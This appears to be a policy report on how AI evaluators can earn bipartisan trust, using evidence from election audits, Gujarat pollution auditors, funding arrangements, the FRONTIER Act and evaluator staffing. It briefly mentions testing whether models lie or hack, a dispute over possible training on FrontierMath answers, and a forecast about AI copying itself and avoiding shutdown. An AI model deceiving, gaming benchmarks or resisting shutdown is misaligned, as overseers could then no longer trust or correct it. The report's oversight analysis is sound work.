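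Before the midterms, Democrats and Republicans trusted local government almost equally. In the Marist Poll's *Election Security, March 2026* (2026), 72% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans were confident that their local government would run fair elections. In October 2024 the figures were 88% and 67%, so this gap also narrowed mainly because Democrats lost trust.

### Do partisan officials produce partisan results?

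When a clerk runs for office as a Democrat or Republican, voters in the other party have an obvious reason to suspect bias. A simple comparison of Democratic and Republican clerks can't easily test this suspicion, because Democratic counties mostly elect Democratic clerks and would favour Democratic candidates whoever the clerk was.

Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson (2024), in *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?*, avoided this problem by collecting data on nearly 5,900 clerk elections and focusing on the close ones. Luck largely decides who wins an almost tied race, so counties where a Democrat barely won should resemble counties where a Republican barely won in everything except the clerk's party. If clerks helped their own side, the two groups would start to differ in later elections.

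Democratic and Republican clerks in similar counties oversaw similar election results, turnout and policies. Ferrer and colleagues suggest that clerks of different parties may agree with each other more than the public does, and that the policies clerks choose may have only modest effects on who wins. Fear of losing the next election does not seem to be the main reason for the similarity. The researchers can't rule out small effects of a clerk's party that would matter in a very close race.

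The study's evidence is also strongest for competitive counties, where the other party has the most reason to keep watch. A clerk in a county that one party dominates might have more freedom to cheat. The study covers past officials, who may differ from candidates who enter politics because they believe the 2020 election was stolen. Most such candidates for statewide election posts in 2026 lost, according to NPR.

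Public opinion is much less favourable than this record. Ferrer's *Partisan or not, local election officials don't tilt elections*, in The Conversation, cites an ABC News/Ipsos poll in which 41% of Americans had little or no confidence in the integrity of the electoral system. The poll asked about the whole system, not about clerks, but local officials have also received harassment and death threats. Officials can clearly do impartial work for years without the losing party giving them credit.

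### What persuades people that a count was fair?

Several experiments have tried to raise confidence in elections directly. One approach is to have members of the party that distrusts the result defend it. *Endorsements from Republican politicians can increase confidence in U.S. elections* (Clayton and Willer, 2023) reports a preregistered survey experiment with 2,101 people, in which real messages from Republican politicians defending the legitimacy of the 2020 election increased people's faith in it. This fits the earlier model, in which a verdict persuades more when it goes against the source's own side.

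Carey and colleagues compared this approach with explaining how officials protect elections. Before the 2022 midterms, they randomly assigned 3,772 Americans to read one of three sets of articles:

- Republican judges, governors and other officials rejecting claims that fraud had decided the 2020 election;
- a warning about false rumours, followed by explanations of the safeguards for mail ballots, drop boxes, voting machines and voter lists;
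- articles about unrelated subjects such as cooking sauces and hiking.

In early 2023 they ran a similar experiment with 2,949 people in Brazil, where President Jair Bolsonaro had made unsupported claims of fraud before losing the 2022 election. Bolsonaro's allies took the place of the Republicans, and the country's electoral court provided the explanations.

| Outcome | Unrelated articles | Allies of the losing candidate | Explanation of safeguards |
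|---|---|---|---|
| Americans who said Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Republicans who said so | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Brazilians confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| The third of Brazilians warmest towards Bolsonaro | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

Both approaches worked, often best on the people who were most suspicious. But most Republicans still didn't accept Biden's victory after reading five articles. In Brazil the explanation worked more consistently, because it also reduced people's estimates of how much fraud there was.

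Cao and Athey (2024), in *Voter Confidence and Electoral Participation*, raised trust by a similar amount, 4 to 6 percentage points on all their measures. These gains are small compared with the swings of 30 points or more that followed some elections.

The explanations in the first American experiment came from a federal cybersecurity agency and began with a warning that "politically-motivated groups" were spreading confusion. In January 2023, Carey and colleagues tested whether the warning helped. Among Republicans, belief in false statements about elections was 41.3% in the control group, 24.4% in the group given the explanations with the warning, and 19.7% in the group given them without it. The researchers suggest that the warning may have made Republicans sceptical, since many of them regard fact-checkers as partisan.

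Even without the warning, people's knowledge improved much more than their trust. Across all participants, 84.5% of the control group and 85.5% of those who read the explanation were confident in the coming 2024 election. Confidence was already high by then, so there was less room to raise it.

It is uncertain how long such effects last. When Carey and colleagues surveyed their first group of Americans again in December 2022 and January 2023, nearly all the effects of the Republican endorsements were too small to detect, though the explanations still reduced some beliefs about fraud. But almost half the participants had dropped out by January, and none of the later estimates differed measurably from the original ones, so the endorsements may have kept some of their effect. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* is more optimistic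 about how long effects last.

Spending more money is a less promising way to gain trust. Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 voters in early 2023 and analysed the 1,813 who passed their attention checks. They told everyone what a national election costs, either as $5 billion in total or as $30 per voter, and confidence did not differ between the two groups. They then described a proposal to raise spending by either 5% or 40%. People were no more likely to think the 40% increase would improve elections than the 5% increase.

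Only 8.3% of voters thought governments spent too little on running elections, while 47.6% thought they spent too much. When asked directly, 59.4% of Democrats agreed that more funding would make them more confident, while 73.9% of Republicans disagreed. These findings cover only what people think when they hear about spending. Better equipment or training could still raise trust by preventing mistakes that voters would notice, such as long queues or misprinted ballots.

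### What carries over to AI testing?

An AI evaluator can keep a transcript of everything the model wrote, so that other people can check the scores as auditors check paper ballots. For example, if an evaluator reported that a model had lied in 60% of its conversations, a Democrat and a Republican could together re-score randomly drawn conversations until they had enough evidence to confirm that it lied in more than half. The arithmetic would be the same as in the audit of Adams and Baker.

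This would catch careless or slanted scoring, but not show that the evaluator had chosen fair tasks or that the model behaves the same way outside the test. An election audit can establish who won because the ballots are the votes, whereas transcripts are only a sample of what a model might do. Repeating the test would produce new answers, and the developer may have changed the model in the meantime.

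In Brazil, explaining election safeguards raised confidence even though the voting machines don't produce a paper record that anyone can verify. An AI evaluator could probably also gain trust by explaining its methods, even if nobody could check its results. The explanation wouldn't make it any more trustworthy, so the evaluator would still need to keep the transcripts.

Party observers are harder to copy in AI evaluation. In an election, the two parties want opposite results, so each has a reason to catch mistakes. When an evaluator tests whether a model can break into computer networks, the developer wants a reassuring result, but it is not obvious who would watch for the other side. A rival developer might, although it may not want strict testing to become normal. Observers from the two parties make the most sense for tests of political slant, where Democrats and Republicans are the sides.

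The winner effect could be worse for an AI evaluator than for election officials. Each party wins elections fairly often, which gives its supporters regular chances to regain trust. An evaluator could publish findings that hurt the same party for years because that party's favoured companies made worse models. It also has no equivalent of the local polling place, where people can see the work for themselves. So if one party's trust fell right after an unwelcome finding, that would be poor evidence that the evaluator had done anything wrong.

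An evaluator can explain its methods before it has results, when neither party knows which side the results will hurt. The experiments suggest that it should describe its safeguards plainly and leave out warnings about its critics' motives. It could also ask politicians from both parties to defend the process, but Carey and colleagues note that people who contradict their own side can lose standing with it. If the same few politicians keep defending the process, they may become less persuasive each time.

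## Who should choose and pay the evaluator?

Taxpayers pay for elections and each party chooses its own observers, but nobody has settled who should pay AI evaluators or who should choose them. Choosing an evaluator is a separate power from paying it, though people often treat independence as only a question of funding. A company can avoid harsh evaluators without paying any of them if it decides who gets access to its model. If it pays into a common fund and somebody else decides who tests the model, it can't easily punish an evaluator for a harsh report.

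Under the White House accord, each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Most auditing works this way, including in finance and food safety, but it gives auditors a financial reason to be lenient. AI policy researchers Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the energy company Enron, whose auditor earned millions in consulting fees from it and overlooked signs of fraud. The best evidence on the effects of changing this arrangement comes from factories in western India.

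### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a certified auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the factory and the regulator.

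The system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

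The experiment covered 473 plants around two cities. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
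- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

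A simple calculation shows why the four changes probably needed each other. Suppose a false report gains an auditor *G*, through repeat business or a bribe. Someone checks the report with probability *p*, and an auditor who is caught loses *L*. Lying pays if:

*G* > *p* × *L*

With *p* = 0.2, the loss *L* has to be more than five times the gain *G* to deter a purely self-interested auditor. Random assignment reduces *G*, because a plant can't rehire an auditor for being lenient. Better pay increases *L*, because an auditor who is struck off loses more. Without checks, *p* is close to zero and even a severe penalty has little effect. Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument, but they introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

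Three differences weaken the comparison with AI. A second engineer can test the same chimney with the same equipment, whereas two competent AI evaluators may honestly disagree about what counts as deception. Paying them to agree could reward whoever copies the usual method. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, while few organisations can test the most advanced models, and developers have to trust those organisations with valuable secrets. Finally, the regulator could fine a plant or cut off its electricity, but the accord gives nobody such power over a developer.

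Duflo and colleagues measured accuracy and pollution, so their experiment is evidence about whether auditors are trustworthy rather than whether the public trusts them. It is still a warning for AI policy, because qualifications, rotation and the threat of being struck off had not stopped auditors from pleasing the plants that hired them. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality review. These would probably help, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

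### Five sources of money

Every source of money creates some conflict of interest. Pollsters rarely ask people to compare these arrangements, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the polls and disputes in earlier sections.

| Who pays | Main conflict of interest | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A harsh report may lose the evaluator a client | Democrats above all, but also Republicans if the company is one they distrust |
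| Government | The administration may want to help its allies or hide its mistakes | The party that does not hold the White House |
| Philanthropists | Donors may prefer findings that support their views about AI | Republicans, if the donors also give to liberal causes, and Democrats in the reverse case |
| Customers or insurers | They care about their own losses more than harm to others | Democrats who want public regulation, and Republicans who fear that insurers will impose political conditions |
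| All developers, through a levy | The industry as a whole may want lenient tests | Republicans who oppose new charges on business, and Democrats if the industry runs the fund |

A government-funded evaluator doesn't have to please a client, but the administration funding it has its own interests. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, its most capable public model, the federal government ordered the company to cut off access to it. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, describes the dispute in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The government cited national security but showed almost none of its evidence, and Anthropic denied that the technique in question was dangerous. The order may have been justified, but many Republicans already disliked Anthropic, so a Democrat had reason to wonder whether a Republican administration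 would have treated another company the same way. Politicians can also cut a government evaluator's budget.

Customers have a better reason than developers to want accurate results. Credit ratings offer some evidence, because some agencies charge the companies they rate and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies and found that the ratings differed more when the agency paid by those companies seemed to have more business at stake.

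However, AI customers don't always have the right to test what they buy. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a leading law school that nearly bought an AI system under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school got the restrictions removed in last-minute negotiations, which suggests that other buyers could too if they read their contracts closely. Even with the right to test, a law school would mainly check whether the system was good at legal work. It would have little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon.

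Insurers would care about a wider range of harms if they had to pay for them. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that insurers could charge less to developers that pass credible outside assessments. They acknowledge that this would need strong liability laws and is difficult because an AI disaster could affect many countries at once. An insurer that excludes such disasters from its policies has no financial reason to test for them.

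### What counts as a developer's money?

A dispute over a mathematics test shows how a developer's funding can damage an evaluator's credibility even without any sign of a false result. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which it kept private so that AI models could not learn the answers in training. The next month OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only after that announcement.

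OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, though Epoch was keeping some back to check for cheating. Some mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement, and admitted it should have insisted on more openness. It said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

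Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken this promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. That version differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and OpenAI may have let its version use more computing power, so the lower score does not prove cheating. But people outside the two organisations had no good way to rule it out. Epoch could have avoided much of the suspicion by naming its funder before OpenAI announced a score, and still more by keeping the solutions from OpenAI.

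Neither political party had a stake in FrontierMath. The reaction would probably have been much worse if a developer had secretly paid for a test of political slant and then been rated the most neutral.

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has stricter rules. It relies on donations and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It once allowed gifts from individual employees of these companies, within limits, but now refuses any donation that an employee of a frontier AI company makes or directs. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, and a Republican who dislikes European technology regulation might object to that contract.

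METR accepts free access and computing credits from developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It calls the credits significant and uses them for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

With enough donations, METR could pay for the credits itself. But a developer that disliked METR's findings could still refuse it early access to unreleased models, whatever METR offered to pay. Only a law or a binding agreement would take away that power.

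### Independent verification organizations

The main proposal in Congress would require developers to give such access to licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Hadfield developed the idea with colleagues at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes it. Hadfield argues that government testing alone would not be enough because the necessary tests do not exist yet, and that a market for licensed verifiers would attract the money and talent to invent them.

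Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* makes a similar case. One of its speakers, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, noted that the American body overseeing financial auditors employs about 800 people, probably more than the whole field of AI assurance. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate donations. But it is still committed to this model, so its optimism about the market deserves some caution.

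Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included IVOs in their June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. In July they put this part into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

- **Who licenses?** A new under secretary of Commerce for AI security, whom the Commerce secretary would appoint. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain their methods. The June draft had given this job to CAISSI, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
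- **Who chooses?** The developer, from among the licensed IVOs. The requirement applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
- **Who pays?** The bill does not say directly. It requires the developer to "retain" an IVO, which normally means hiring and paying one.

The bill has more explicit rules for a separate yearly audit, which also covers smaller developers and checks whether a company follows its own safety plan. The company may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The section on IVOs does not ban fees that depend on the result. It leaves conflicts of interest to rules that the under secretary would have 180 days to write.

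This is close to Gujarat's old system, in which plants chose and paid state-certified auditors. An IVO might depend on its clients even more than those auditors did, since only a few developers are large enough to need one. Losing a single client could cost it much of its income.

The bill has some protections. The developer must give the IVO unredacted records and access to its systems. The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad one. The under secretary could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings. This resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require random checks or a different IVO to do them.

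An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless it had warned the developer and recommended adequate fixes. But the bill would protect it from lawsuits over such a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. In the earlier calculation, *L* would be mostly the licence, and *p* would depend on how often the under secretary chose to check.

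According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. These reports might reveal a problem, but only after companies had relied on the IVOs for some time.

### Would the two parties accept it?

Hadfield presents the model as a compromise between the right's distrust of government and the left's distrust of markets. It could also fail because Republicans might object to the federal licence and Democrats to the private verifier.

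Early support was bipartisan. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, called it the most promising bill so far on the risks of frontier AI. Fathom welcomed it, and in September CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI had endorsed it. OpenAI's backing makes the bill look practical, but could make critics of the industry suspect that it is too lenient.

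The June draft met more resistance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. A House Democratic commission on AI considered the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Germer's *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) called the July bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification.

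In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The same month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

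### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose a way for developers to pay evaluators without choosing them. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. At the spending levels Koivula and Tlaie cite, $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Six such companies would together contribute between $60 million and $300 million.

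An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors after a set period. It would also give them a protected way to report interference. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation would do little by itself, but this proposal would also change who picks the assessor.

The fund would still depend on AI companies, because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to set it up and provide the first money. No single company could dismiss its assessor, but the companies together could push for easy tests or stop contributing. Fact-checkers had a similar problem when Meta paid for much of their work. A compulsory levy would be more secure, though it would need a law, and opponents would probably call it a tax.

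The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of running the register. An amendment could have the fee pay for IVOs as well and let the under secretary assign them to developers. Random assignment would be difficult with only two or three licensed IVOs, but developers still could not choose the most lenient one. The under secretary's choices could become partisan, so the assignments would need to follow a fixed rule that a new administration could not quietly change.

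### When donors become the story

Philanthropy avoids most of these problems, but the donors' other gifts can become a political issue. In May 2026 the conservative Daily Signal reported that three groups giving Anthropic feedback on how its Claude models handle elections had all received significant funding from left-leaning organisations (Lucas, 2026, *AI Claims Political Neutrality*). The article's figures only partly support this claim.

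| Partner | Left-leaning donors the article names | Conservative or libertarian donors it names |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project | Omidyar Network and Ford Foundation (no amounts given) | None |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Packard Foundation, $1.7 million; Coefficient Giving, $976,000; Hewlett Foundation, $350,000 | Bradley and Scaife foundations, each more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024 |
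| Future of Free Speech | None | Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, $35,144; Atlas Network, $25,000 |

The claim is strongest for the Collective Intelligence Project, whose advisers include a former head of the liberal group MoveOn and a Democratic Party fundraiser. It is incomplete for the Foundation for American Innovation, since the conservative foundations gave at least $1.2 million in total. The article names no left-leaning donor for the Future of Free Speech, which is based at Vanderbilt University. In 2024 that group found that chatbots refused prompts more often when the likely answer was right-of-centre than when it was left-of-centre, and a liberal donor would be unlikely to pay for that finding.

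Zach Graves, the president of the Foundation for American Innovation, defended it by telling Lucas that no single funder provides more than 10% of its revenue. That claim needs checking, because a $1.7 million grant would fit the limit only if the foundation took in at least $17 million a year or received the grant over several years.

Lucas also reports a conflict of interest unrelated to party. The Omidyar Network and the Ford Foundation both fund the Collective Intelligence Project, which advised Anthropic, and both had bought shares in the company. A rule like METR's, which covers AI companies and their employees, would not necessarily exclude money from such investors.

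Critics could make the same kind of case against METR, which also lists the Packard Foundation among its donors. Liberal critics could make it against an evaluator with conservative donors, and the ChatGPT experiment suggests that Democrats would react about as strongly as Republicans. The Foundation for American Innovation was criticised even though it had taken money from both sides, but Graves could cite that fact in reply. The Collective Intelligence Project did not respond to Lucas's questions.

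## Who should work for the evaluator?

METR refuses money from AI companies, but it still faced questions about its staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" and gave METR as an example. A New York Post article, *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), then described METR as a group of "woke elitists" with roots in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry about AI, and one of the best known, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a big early investor in Anthropic before he went to prison for fraud.

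### The dispute over METR

Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported a broader complaint from some White House officials and AI executives, who saw existing evaluators as too closely tied to the top AI companies. For example, METR had investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR.

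METR answered that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The second answer matters more because the complaint was about people rather than money. It would be more reassuring if METR had also said when Christiano and OpenAI began to discuss the seat. METR has been open about its wider social ties, reporting that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

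AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is probably true, and it explains why evaluators have ties to developers, but a sceptical reader still has to decide how much to discount the findings.

Other critics were more concerned with politics. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, describes AI evaluators as part of "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. It also argues that people who once wanted to police social media are moving into AI. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who suggested ways to limit the reach of Donald Trump's Facebook posts in 2021 and advised an OpenAI grant programme in 2023.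 This is weak evidence about evaluators, because advising on grants is different from testing models. Someone's opinion on immigration doesn't affect whether they can tell that a model broke into a server, but it does suggest to Republicans that METR's leader is not on their side.

None of these critics showed that METR had changed a finding to help anyone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have made this less prominent.

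### The opposite complaint

Some people who want AI development stopped think evaluators are too friendly to developers. They point out that staff who depend on developers for access have a reason not to criticise them in public. Many of the staff also used to work for developers, or have friends who still do. They also object that testing models one at a time lets companies carry on until somebody else proves a danger, when companies should have to prove their models are safe first.

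People who defend the evaluators reply that legislators will find it easier to require tests if competent testers already exist. They also note that financial regulators hire from banks because few other people understand banking. The argument about who has to prove what is about the law, and no hiring policy could settle it.

SE Gyges, who also thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, suggests judging it by the rules for accountants. Under those rules, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, as would one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers. SE Gyges thinks the rules would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, and challenges it to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. A review would cost little compared with replacing staff, and would give METR and its critics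 more concrete findings to argue about.

Concerns about evaluators' ideology and about their closeness to developers call for different remedies. If evaluators share one outlook, they should hire people with other outlooks. If they are close to developers, they should hire people without such ties and restrict staff moves between evaluators and developers. A single hire can help with one problem and make the other worse.

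| Possible recruit | Shared outlook | Closeness to developers |
|---|---|---|
| Former Anthropic safety researcher | Worse | Worse |
| Former OpenAI engineer who thinks AI's dangers are exaggerated | Better | Worse |
| Campaigner for a halt to AI development | Worse, to those who think evaluators are alarmist | Better |
| Government security tester with no ties to AI companies | Better | Better |

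The last recruit looks ideal but may need months of training, and there are few such people.

### Movement between evaluators and developers

Evaluators have a written standard on independence, a set of minimum conditions called AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs this network. The AEF-1 checklist includes whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

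Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses jobs people have just left and jobs they are about to take. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three examples:

- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of its models.
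- Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and is credited in a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.

In the first case, METR could truthfully answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job talks itself, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but the standard did not require the person to step aside.

Research on other professions suggests that the prospect of a job can influence people's judgments. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Banning evaluators from assessing a company while negotiating a job with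 it would therefore address only part of the problem.

The hope of a better job can also make people work harder. Elisabeth Kempf found in *The Job Rating Game* (2020) that credit rating analysts whom investment banks later hired had tended to be more accurate than their colleagues. The banks apparently wanted skilled analysts. Developers presumably want skilled evaluators too, so a rule that barred METR's staff from ever joining a developer could drive away some of the best applicants.

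### Nonpartisan and bipartisan staffing

Rules on conflicts of interest would do little about the politics of an evaluator's staff. Some institutions deal with this by being nonpartisan, which means keeping politics out of hiring and limiting what staff may do in public. Others are bipartisan and hire known partisans from both sides so that they can watch each other.

A nonpartisan body such as the Congressional Budget Office can choose the best candidate for every job, but its staff can drift towards one party without anyone intending it, as voter registrations at the office show. A nonpartisan evaluator would probably drift too, because it would recruit from universities and technology companies, where Democrats outnumber Republicans.

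New York City's Board of Elections uses the bipartisan model. State law requires equal representation of the two main parties, from the commissioners down to the ordinary staff. Party organisations have a large say in who gets the jobs, and journalists and city investigators have repeatedly found nepotism and incompetence. In June 2021 the board published preliminary results for the mayoral primary that included about 135,000 test ballots nobody had cleared from the system. The board employed staff from both parties, and neither party stood to gain from the mistake.

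The bipartisan model also has no obvious place for independents, or for people who disagree about AI for reasons unrelated to party. Someone who thinks AI could end humanity may be a Republican or a Democrat, so an evaluator with equal numbers of both could still consist entirely of effective altruists. Excluding effective altruists would not prevent the whole staff from being Democrats.

For most tests of dangerous abilities, the nonpartisan model seems better, because skill matters more than outlook when there is a clear right answer. Political balance is more useful where staff must judge questions that divide the parties, such as whether an answer about abortion is neutral. An evaluator could hire its engineers without regard to party and bring in known partisans only for these judgements.

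### Do politically mixed teams do better work?

The best-known study of this question is *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2019), in which Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from how much the person contributed to conservative and to liberal articles, and checked this measure by surveying some editors about their politics. They then compared the political mix of each article's editors with the article's quality.

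Wikipedia articles by balanced teams of committed liberals and conservatives were of higher quality than those by politically uniform teams. The difference was clearest for political articles but also appeared for science articles. On the pages where editors discuss changes, these polarised teams had longer debates than teams of moderates, and their debates were more competitive but also more constructive. The polarised teams also appealed more often to Wikipedia's written policies.

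Editors chose which articles to work on, so a wider range of people may have been drawn to articles that were already good. Shi and colleagues also measured the articles' quality, not whether readers in both parties trusted them. For an evaluator, the most useful finding may be that editors used written policies. People who disagree about politics need some other way to settle an argument, and Wikipedia has detailed rules about sources and neutral wording. A politically mixed team without an agreed scoring guide might argue without settling anything.

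Courts provide evidence less open to the first objection, because they assign judges to panels more or less at random. In *Judicial Partisanship and Obedience to Legal Doctrine* (1998), Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller studied three-judge panels in Washington that reviewed government agencies' decisions. Precedent told the judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of the law. When this went against the majority's political preferences, panels with at least one judge from the other side followed the precedent considerably more often than panels drawn entirely from one side. Cross and Tiller suggest that the lone judge is a potential whistleblower, who could expose the majority's disregard for precedent by dissenting.

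This suggests an evaluator may not need equal numbers of staff from each side. One or two people from the less represented side could make a difference if they can see all the evidence and publish their disagreements. They would need enough technical skill for colleagues to take their objections seriously.

### Tests that opponents design together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and try to agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean. A neutral colleague often helps settle disputes. An evaluator could use this method without changing its permanent staff.

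Collaboration between opponents can work well when their disagreement is narrow. Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. They reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral party, and published *Income and Emotional Well-being* in 2023. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy people and kept rising for the rest. Each researcher had been partly right, because Kahneman's original questions did not distinguish well between happy and very happy people.

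A wider disagreement about AI was much harder to resolve. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The two groups spent eight weeks looking for the reasons they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

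The two groups found some questions whose answers should bring them closer. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar body would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected even this to close only a small part of the gap. But sceptics had said in advance which evaluation result would worry them more, so it would be awkward for them to dismiss that result later because of who worked at METR.

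A METR researcher and a critic who thinks deception tests are alarmist could design one together, agreeing on the tasks, what counts as a lie and how many lies would be worrying. The main drawback is that agreeing on a design can take months, and a developer may have replaced the model by then, so the method suits tests that an evaluator will reuse on many models. It also fails if the critic has more to gain from refusing to agree.

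### What staffing rules cost in expertise

Suppose an evaluator has 20 technical staff, eight of whom left an AI developer within the past four years: four left OpenAI, three left Anthropic and one left Google. The table shows how many of the 20 could evaluate each company's model under different rules.

| Rule | OpenAI model | Anthropic model | Google model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20 | 20 | 20 |
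| Four years before assessing a former employer | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| Four years before assessing a former employer or its competitors | 12 | 12 | 12 |

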